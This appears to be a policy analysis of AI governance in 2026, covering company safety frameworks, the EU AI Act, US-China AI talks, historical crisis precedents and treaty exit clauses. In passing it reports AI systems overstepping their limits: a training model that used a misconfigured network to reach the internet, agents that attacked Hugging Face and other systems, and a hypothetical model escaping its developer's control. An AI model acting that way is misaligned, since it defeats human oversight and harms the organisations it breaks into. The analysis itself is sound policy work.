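At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. They created no body to check compliance. At the next summit, in Paris nine months later, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China signed.

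ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, published their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how to assess risks, and auditors can certify that a company follows it. American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to the committee that wrote it. Rivals could agree on it partly because its requirements are so light. Certification shows that a company has a procedure for handling risks, but a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

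California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But each company writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI does too, and it keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its main policy. The companies can probably weaken those extra promises without breaking the law.

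Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, according to Chatham House. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, but GCSP still described it as a discussion draft in July.

Since 2023, China has required companies to register most public chatbots. The required tests concentrate on forbidden content, and the rules don't cover research or internal use, where some of the worst accidents of 2026 began. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a framework for more extreme risks, but it is only guidance.

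### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the promise always had an exception, which grew over time. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause.

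Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead promises delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are handling the risk well, it will delay until it handles the risk at least as well. Anthropic has not promised to wait when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation most like a race. The bar for "highly capable" was also very high, since the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

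The company's main reason is the prisoner's dilemma again. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't say the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
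- Governments have moved slowly on AI safety and now care more about competitiveness.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND says that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

Critics focused on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level. But they point out that a pause would have been a believable warning, and that reporting unacceptable risks while still releasing the model will not have the same effect.

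Anthropic is right that pausing alone might achieve little. But some competitor will nearly always be careless, so Anthropic could use the same argument to avoid almost any burdensome precaution. The company also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is a statement of intent rather than a commitment.

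OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

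Such clauses can trigger one another. Suppose five companies all use an expensive safeguard. The first will drop it if a newcomer releases a model without it, the second if one of the other four has dropped it, the third if two have, and so on. One newcomer without the safeguard then causes all five to drop it. But if the second company waits until two others have dropped it, only the first does. A small change to one company's policy can therefore determine whether a standard survives.

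Safeguards can also decline by mistake. Suppose two companies match what they see of each other's safeguards, but some measures are secret, so each sees only 90% of what the other does. If both start at 100 and they adjust in turn, the fifth adjustment takes safeguards down to 59, although neither company wanted to cut them. To prevent this, each would have to stay about 11% above what it saw. (Real safeguards don't come in a single number.)

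If companies kept to a minimum standard whatever their competitors did, any decline in safety standards would stop at that level. Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It will also make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost. Laws can also set a minimum and apply it to newcomers.

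### What governments do to rules under pressure

Governments often write security exceptions into laws from the start. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so in a war it would not restrain the uses growing fastest.

The Act also allows waivers. For exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives, a national authority can allow a high-risk system onto the market for a limited time before it has passed the usual checks. In urgent cases, police or civil protection agencies can start using a system without permission. They must apply for permission during or soon after its use, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. These waivers leave the rule in place because they expire and someone has to justify them.

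Postponement is harder to judge, because a delayed rule may never take effect. In April 2020 the EU took only three weeks to delay its new rules on medical devices by a year, so that manufacturers and regulators could concentrate on COVID-19. The rules took effect in May 2021, but the EU later gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

The EU has since delayed much of the AI Act without any emergency. Duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. A law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Chatham House sees a wider retreat from safety in the EU, driven by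 industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and a desire for growth.

The delay left in place the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. The law that set the delay also banned AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The EU changed its law in public, about eight months after the first proposal, while Anthropic needed only its board's approval to drop its promise to pause.

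### Tightening after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's response to the accidents of summer 2026 suggests that competition does not always lead companies to loosen their safeguards. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After a model in training used a misconfigured network to get limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites the company's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

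OpenAI has also cut its training environments off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It now requires a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that a model is safe enough, and accepts that this will slow releases.

OpenAI made this pause without waiting for a promise from its competitors, which is evidence that a company can stop alone. But it lost only 11 days, and it could have faced lawsuits and lost customers if its agents had broken into more systems. A company would find it much harder to pause for several months to deal with a danger that nobody had yet seen.

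The White House's response was voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

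1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The signatories accepted that turning it into law might eventually make sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

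The accord has become more specific since then. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees' first meetings, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps could make the accord harder to drop, because a company that has hired an auditor would have to end a contract, and a committee of its own directors would know why. If the deadlines pass and nobody can name the auditors, the accord is probably no stronger than a summit pledge.

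### What American and Chinese documents have in common

GCSP finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same few extreme risks: AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. In May 2026, Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

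China and the United States use similar thresholds to decide which models need special attention. TC260's framework has a separate tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations, and the draft American law would use a comparable threshold. Documents from both countries support testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

But GCSP's examples differ greatly in authority. The American ones include an executive order that sets up voluntary testing and a draft law that Congress hasn't passed, while the Chinese ones include guidance and a framework by a laboratory in Shanghai. These examples are good evidence of what experts in both countries consider dangerous, but weaker evidence of what either government would require of its leading companies.

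The United States and China both accept the principle of human control over weapons but leave themselves plenty of room in how they apply it. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2022 China proposed banning only those autonomous weapons that have several extreme features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, and few militaries would want such a weapon.

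| Question | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers test for extreme risks before release? | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, in guidance |
| Can the government block a public release? | The June order rules out compulsory approval | Yes, through registration |
| Should rules cover political content? | The constitution protects most political speech | Yes, this is central |
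| Can foreigners inspect models? | Companies decide, for now | No access to secret weights or training, according to Chatham House |
| Should an international body govern AI? | No | Yes, and China has proposed a new one based in Shanghai |

Mass manipulation is probably the weakest item on the shared list, because a Chinese official might count criticism of the Communist Party as manipulation, while an American court would protect it as free speech.

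The two governments agree more on what to test than on who may demand a test or see the results. Their agreement on what to test could survive a break in relations, because each can test its own companies' models without the other's help. But their methods would gradually diverge, and neither would know whether the other was still testing.

### Keeping a common vocabulary

Two international scientific efforts could slow that drift. The International AI Safety Report sorts dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, so people in different countries can tell which kind others mean. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, including Americans and Chinese, and all of them serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

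The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have both already continued without American government support. Time reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the report's second edition, which came out anyway. That same month the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but the General Assembly approved them by a large majority.

A common vocabulary can deteriorate even while governments are talking. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, but on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. An American official who now warns of an incident involving super intelligence may be referring to an ordinary chatbot. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese proposal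 on AI *anquan* could be about preventing accidents, keeping out spies or both.

The scientific reports can record such differences and give translators a reference. They are less useful for new events, since a yearly report can't include a term for a kind of accident that first happens after it is published. But scientists who have spent months agreeing on definitions know whom to ask, and they may keep writing to each other after their governments stop.

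The US government can't remove American professors from the UN panel, but it can stop its own experts from taking part in such work. In February 2025 it stopped federal scientists from attending a meeting of the UN's climate panel in Hangzhou, which went ahead without them.

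## Whether alarm about AI brings rivals together

Some international rules exist only because something went badly wrong first. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect international rules on AI to come about the same way. They wrote the paper for Chatham House in March 2026, when the United States and China had held no official talks on AI for almost two years.

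Some argue that national interests, rather than a lack of ideas, have always been the obstacle to cooperation. The US government can regulate its own AI companies whenever it likes, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China won't let foreigners examine secret models. Smaller countries want access to the technology and worry that strict rules would slow their growth. Better summits or clearer principles can't change these interests.

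A crisis might bring rivals together. If AI failures froze the world's financial markets, or a model escaped its developer's control, doing nothing could become more dangerous for leaders than cooperating. Officials who normally block proposals would lose influence for a while, and governments could quickly agree to things they had refused for years. The opportunity would be short, because attention fades and old interests return. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for a crisis they hope won't come. They think crises tend to produce rules of some kind, though not necessarily good ones, and that countries which haven't prepared will have to live with rules written by others.

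Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a warning of what happens when the conditions are wrong, so the failures of 2020 don't refute their case. They rely more on successes, especially the treaties after the Chernobyl disaster and the reforms after the 2008 financial crash.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radioactive dust set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden. Swedish scientists concluded from the mix of particles and the wind direction that a Soviet reactor had probably failed. Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences, almost three days after the explosion.

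On 26 September, five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One requires a government to notify other countries promptly of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can request and offer help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on the first day.

Government experts had negotiated the two texts in about four weeks that summer. They worked this fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985. The guidelines were voluntary, and they had not led Moscow to report the accident in April.

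Cold War tensions, which Wilkinson and colleagues say had blocked binding rules until Chernobyl, were already easing before the accident. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985, met President Reagan that November because he wanted better relations with the West. An earlier Soviet leader might have kept denying the accident. By Drezner's test, the accident was probably necessary for the treaties, since governments had settled for voluntary guidelines the year before, but it may not have been enough without a Soviet leader who was ready to cooperate.

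The treaties of 1986 also dealt with the easiest part of the problem. Promising to warn people is easy until there is something to report, and no country had to change its reactors. Governments did not agree on a treaty on running nuclear power stations safely until 1994, and it relies on them reviewing each other's reports, without penalties. If AI followed the same course, an accident might quickly lead to a duty to warn other countries, while limits on the models themselves would take much longer and be weaker.

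Even the duty to warn has gaps. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, and Russia denied responsibility. The treaty may not have required a warning, because the radiation was too weak to harm people in other countries, but that decision was left to the government that would have had to give the warning.

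### The crash of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, met in Washington two months later. At their next summit, in London on 2 April 2009, they created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers in the world's financial system and coordinates national rules.

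The board replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 group of rich democracies had set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. The crash led the forum, whose members were mostly allied countries, to expand in 2009 and admit their main rival, mainland China. The network of AI institutes, which excludes China, could in principle expand the same way.

The United States and China still disagreed about money. Less than two weeks before the London summit, the head of China's central bank called for a new international currency to reduce the world's dependence on the dollar. But each country would have suffered from the other's economic collapse. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the crash, wrote in his memoirs that Russia had proposed to China that both countries sell their bonds issued by two big American mortgage companies, which would have deepened the crisis. China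 held hundreds of billions of dollars of these bonds and, by his account, declined.

The Financial Stability Board has lasted, though its charter creates no legal duties. Members have to turn their agreements into national law, which can take a long time. Regulators finished Basel III, the new rules on how much capital banks must hold, in 2017. Britain has postponed the last parts to January 2027, partly to see what the United States does. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the reforms, although the crash had hurt them too.

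### When a crisis leads to rules

Wilkinson and colleagues give four reasons why the response to the crash worked. The crash hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it was spreading, suitable institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries could act without waiting for everyone's approval. Chernobyl suggests that having a draft text also helps. In both cases, no major government could expect to gain by letting the problem continue.

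The table compares these cases with three others.

| Crisis | Was the harm shared? | Did governments agree on the cause? | Was there a text or body to build on? | Could a rival gain? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Across much of Europe | Yes, within days | IAEA and its guidelines | Hardly | Two treaties in five months |
| Financial crash, 2008 | By all major economies | Broadly | The G20 and a smaller forum | Not much | A new board and stricter bank rules |
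| WannaCry, 2017 | In about 100 countries, at random | Many did, after some months | No body with authority over it | Only the attackers | Very little |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Everywhere | No | The WHO and its regulations | Yes, by shifting blame | New rules after four years or more |
| AI break-ins, summer 2026 | Only by a few organisations | Yes, because developers admitted them | Earlier US–China talks | Possibly | An incident channel, with details unpublished |

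WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers for ransom, is the older case most like an AI accident. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in a single day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering an internet address. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Britain reorganised how it handles cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that little changed internationally, because no organisation had the authority or a plan to respond.

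Governments don't have to agree completely on the cause of an accident to cooperate after it. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave the IAEA an unexpectedly detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the agency's advisers concluded that the reactor's design had mattered more than they had thought. In 1986, governments only needed to know that a Soviet reactor had exploded and that the Soviet government had not told them. After an AI accident, they would need to agree on whose model was involved and that nobody had ordered the attack, but they could work out later why the model did it.

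Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three detailed case studies for variety, so the cases can't show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules. Such rules can also come without a crisis. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned military bases in Antarctica and let each inspect the other's stations there. But they had little at stake in Antarctica compared with what rival powers have at stake in AI.

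### Why an AI accident could divide rivals

Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, an AI agent's attack might leave no evidence of where it came from. If the attack was an accident, a government that mistakes it for a deliberate one may retaliate before the developer has traced it.

The harm could also fall mostly on one side. Most of the known accidents of 2026 involved American models, and many of the victims were in the United States or allied countries. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen these accidents as an American problem and a reason for the United States to control its companies better. If a Chinese model damaged the American power grid, Congress would probably demand limits on Chinese AI long before considering a treaty that also bound American companies.

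Fear could also speed up the race, because an AI accident can reveal a capability that rivals want. If a model breaks into a bank by accident, its owner could use it to break into banks on purpose. Chernobyl, by contrast, showed other countries nothing they wanted to copy. In the case of Mythos, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were "impressed by the model to the point of despair". Some of them had already complained that they lacked the computing power to keep up. People who feel this way will want more chips, even if they also want safety rules.

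The launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had a similar effect on the United States. Americans realised that a Soviet rocket able to reach orbit could also carry a warhead across the world. Within a year, the US government had created a civilian space agency and a military research agency and increased spending on missiles. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 their government knew that the United States had the lead.

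Some American officials also treat AI attacks as a reason to compete. In November 2026, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also led the American side of the AI dialogue, so alarm can lead the same government both to talk to its rival and to race against it.

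The argument that a crisis would bring rivals together is strongest for an accident that hurts several great powers at once, has an obvious source and doesn't reveal an ability that anyone wants. A failure that spread through banks in New York, London and Shanghai might meet these conditions. A model that got into military networks might be more dangerous, but it would reveal an ability that governments want.

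### The talks from Woodside to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi met at a country estate in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The two presidents agreed to hold government talks on the subject.

A large American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials had dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.

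Jake Sullivan and Remler explain the Chinese response differently. Sullivan thinks Beijing was less interested in such risks because Chinese companies concentrated on putting AI to use in factories and other industries, not on building a machine that could do any intellectual work. Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts this. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, and that American negotiators should be wary of its claims to be uninterested. Chinese officials would become more cooperative once they saw the danger for themselves if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, they may have seen it already and been holding out for something in return.

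In Lima in November 2024, shortly before leaving office, Biden agreed with Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement still allowed other uses of AI in nuclear command systems, such as sorting radar signals or recommending targets. Neither side offered a way to verify compliance. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

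Official US-China talks on AI stopped under Trump, whose administration took a much more relaxed view of AI risk. Relations between the two countries were also terrible in early 2025, during the tariff war. But Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea that October, and the AI talks did not resume over the winter.

The war in Iran probably helped the May 2026 talks in Beijing by accident. Trump had planned to visit at the end of March but asked for a delay because of the war and went in mid-May. The delay meant that the presidents met after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, the model that alarmed their governments.

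A few days before the visit, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for AI but had not decided what form it should take. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. The summit led Bessent to promise a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists, but the incident channel took four more months.

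OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent worked on an AI safety channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those discussions as part of the trade consultations. At the end of the three-day summit, the two governments announced the dialogue and the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the "next" meeting of the dialogue would be held by November, so it apparently counted the September discussions as the first.

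The events of 2026 partly support the prediction by Wilkinson and colleagues. Alarm helped restart talks within months of their paper, without an event on the scale of Chernobyl or the crash. But the result so far is an announcement, whereas they predicted durable, binding rules.

### November 2026 as a test

The new arrangement soon faced a spy scandal and a fight over chips.

| Date | What strained relations | What went ahead |
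|---|---|---|
| Late October | Reports of a Chinese spy operation against Nvidia's chief executive | – |
| 10 November | – | Bessent says the Shenzhen meeting will advance the AI dialogue |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces that its chief executive is leaving | – |
| 13 November | – | The Board of Trade, set up to reduce tariffs, meets for the first time |
| 16 November | New American limits on China's access to AI chips | – |
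| 18–20 November | – | Maritime safety talks in Shanghai |
| 19 November | – | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The New York Times reported in late October that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a Chinese woman at a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. It said American intelligence officials believed the Chinese government had recruited her to spy on him. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) notes that NPR had not confirmed the report and that China's foreign ministry called the spying claims baseless. American authorities have not reached a final conclusion about the woman, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Affair Allegations And Board Probe*.

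On 8 November Huang admitted to his staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Nvidia's board announced an investigation the same day, but said it had no reason to think that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Huang's resignation removed the most influential American advocate of selling chips to China, who had accompanied Trump to Beijing in May. CNA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid deepening scandal* suggests that his departure could have far-reaching effects on export policy.

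Four days after the company's announcement, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on chips. Earlier controls mostly covered shipments to China, but a Chinese company can train a model without importing anything by renting computers in another country. The new rule restricts this remote access to AI chips and servers, and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. It does not appear to change the policy of licensing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Bessent said was buying few of them anyway.

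The scandal probably made the rule more likely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already facing criticism over chips that had reached China, and Bessent had publicly pointed out that Lutnick's department had not blacklisted the Singapore company. But the US government had been tightening its chip controls for four years, so it might well have closed the gap anyway.

According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. As Treasury secretary, Bessent therefore oversaw both the AI dialogue and the measure most likely to upset it. He could coordinate the two, but Beijing also knew he was responsible for both and could easily have suspended the dialogue in response to the rule.

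Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing blamed the new limits on divisions within the American government and saw Trump as its best hope of preventing more.

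The two presidents talked for about an hour on 19 November. Trump did not raise the Huang affair, and Bessent said it never came up. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

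In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent gave two versions of the understanding on those decisions. He first said that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a general to order an attack and leave AI weapons to choose every target, which the first might forbid. Neither government has published a text, so outsiders cannot tell which version, if either, Xi accepted.

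The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments at least put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Shenzhen understanding is too vague to prevent this.

Trump's own comments were no clearer. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At about the same time, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

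It is also unclear from the public record whether the dialogue has met separately since September, including for the round due in November. Reports of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a session of technical officials. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other important minerals to the United States was due to expire later in November. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

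The events of November therefore showed that neither leader was looking for an excuse to end the AI talks, but they are weak evidence of anything more. The scandal embarrassed an American company and the US administration, which had reportedly known of the allegations for some time, so Trump had little to gain by discussing it with Xi. The chip rule hurt China, but not enough for China to risk the trade truce.

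### Alarm, trade or good summits

Alarm about AI, the trade truce and the leaders' wish for successful summits could each help explain the agreements of 2026, but they would affect different parts of the arrangement.

The timing suggests that alarm renewed American interest in talks with China. Trump's officials showed little interest in the dialogue they inherited, and a truce reached in October 2025 did not revive it. They changed their minds in the weeks after Mythos appeared, and officials told reporters that the model was the reason. Alarm may also explain why China was more willing to talk than it had been in Geneva. A program that can break into banks and hospitals is a much more concrete danger than a machine that might escape human control. But officials like to present their decisions as responses to danger, and there is little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders thought.

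The trade truce better explains who runs the talks and why they continued in November. Trade negotiators handle AI along with tariffs and farm products, and both governments have reasons to avoid a new trade war. China wants fewer export controls, while the United States needs Chinese minerals. Trump also wants sales for American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. If so, AI talks may benefit from the truce without being a reason for it.

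The leaders' interest in summits would explain the form of the agreements, with their one-sentence descriptions and unwritten understanding. Presidents who meet three times in a year need something to announce each time, and an AI channel sounds important, costs almost nothing and offends few voters. But this doesn't explain why they chose AI over the many other possible subjects for a new channel.

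Most likely, alarm put AI on the agenda, the truce made it possible to discuss, and the summits set the deadlines. The three overlapped throughout 2026, so it is hard to say whether alarm alone would have been enough. There were no talks during the trade war of early 2025, but there was also much less alarm then.

The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and technical officials still meet to work out when to warn each other, alarm about AI will look like the stronger reason for the talks. If the AI talks stop along with the tariff talks, they probably depended on trade. Democrats will take control of Congress that month and are likely to investigate what the administration knew about the Huang affair. That could make friendly summits harder for Trump to defend. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has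 two years left in office, and the first AI dialogue ended when the presidency last changed hands.

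## What makes an arrangement last through a crisis

When the US–China AI talks lapsed in 2025, neither government had to give notice or explain itself, because they had published no rules for pausing or ending the talks. Governments can write such rules in advance and organise the daily work so that less of it depends on new political decisions. A well-designed arrangement can make pausing and coming back more attractive than leaving for good, though it cannot stop a government that is determined to leave.

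### A costly way out

An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner note in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that almost all trade agreements have such a clause, while the SALT nuclear arms agreements did not.

In their model, a government wants to keep a trade agreement but can't predict the pressure it will face at home. In a bad year, its industries demand protection so strongly that it gains more by raising tariffs than by keeping its word. If its partner then retaliates forever, the agreement ends. An escape clause lets the government break the rule for one round, openly accept a penalty and then go back to cooperating. Its partner tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

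The repeated game from earlier shows how large the penalty should be. In this example, the normal payoffs are T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ is 0.7, and a one-off crisis raises T to 9.

| Choice in the crisis | This round | Later rounds, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Cheat and end cooperation for good | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Use an escape clause with a penalty of 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

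Under a rigid rule the government cheats, because 11.3 is more than 10. With the escape clause, it pays 3 points and comes back.

A penalty below 2 would be too small, because a government gains 2 points by cheating even in normal times and would use the escape clause in every round. If the penalty were above about 4.7, the government would rather cheat and leave. If a war scare cuts δ to 0.49, that upper limit falls to about 1.9, which is below the minimum of 2, so no penalty works. An escape clause can therefore help when pressure rises suddenly, but not when a government no longer expects much of a future with its partner.

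An international body only has to check whether the government has complied with the penalty and tell the other members, so nobody has to use force. A government that suspended joint testing of AI models might have to publish its reasons, keep answering incident messages and pay for the next exercise.

A clause that lets governments temporarily suspend their commitments is riskier for limits on AI models than for tariffs. A country can lower a tariff again, but a government that suspended a limit on training for six months could train a model its rival couldn't match, and would still have that model when the limit resumed.

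Rosendorff and Milner also think escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can sometimes suspend. But *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (a 2018 CESifo working paper) finds, in a different model, that the possibility of exit makes it best for countries to start with less ambitious cooperation.

### Leaving for good

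A withdrawal clause works like insurance, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). Governments join more readily if they can leave when conditions change, and a long notice period protects them from a partner's sudden exit. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites political scientist Barbara Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems are more likely to have longer notice periods.

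A notice period also gives a country time to change its mind. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden brought the country back 107 days later. The delay kept the absence short only because voters replaced Trump, who withdrew the country again in January 2026 after returning to office.

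Many arms control treaties let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. That treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed only one more day, because it had halted an earlier withdrawal with one day of notice left. Many governments still don't accept that it left, but they could not make it comply.

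The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a stricter withdrawal rule. A country at war when its 12 months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The rule therefore binds a government when it most wants to leave, but no nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty, perhaps partly because of such terms.

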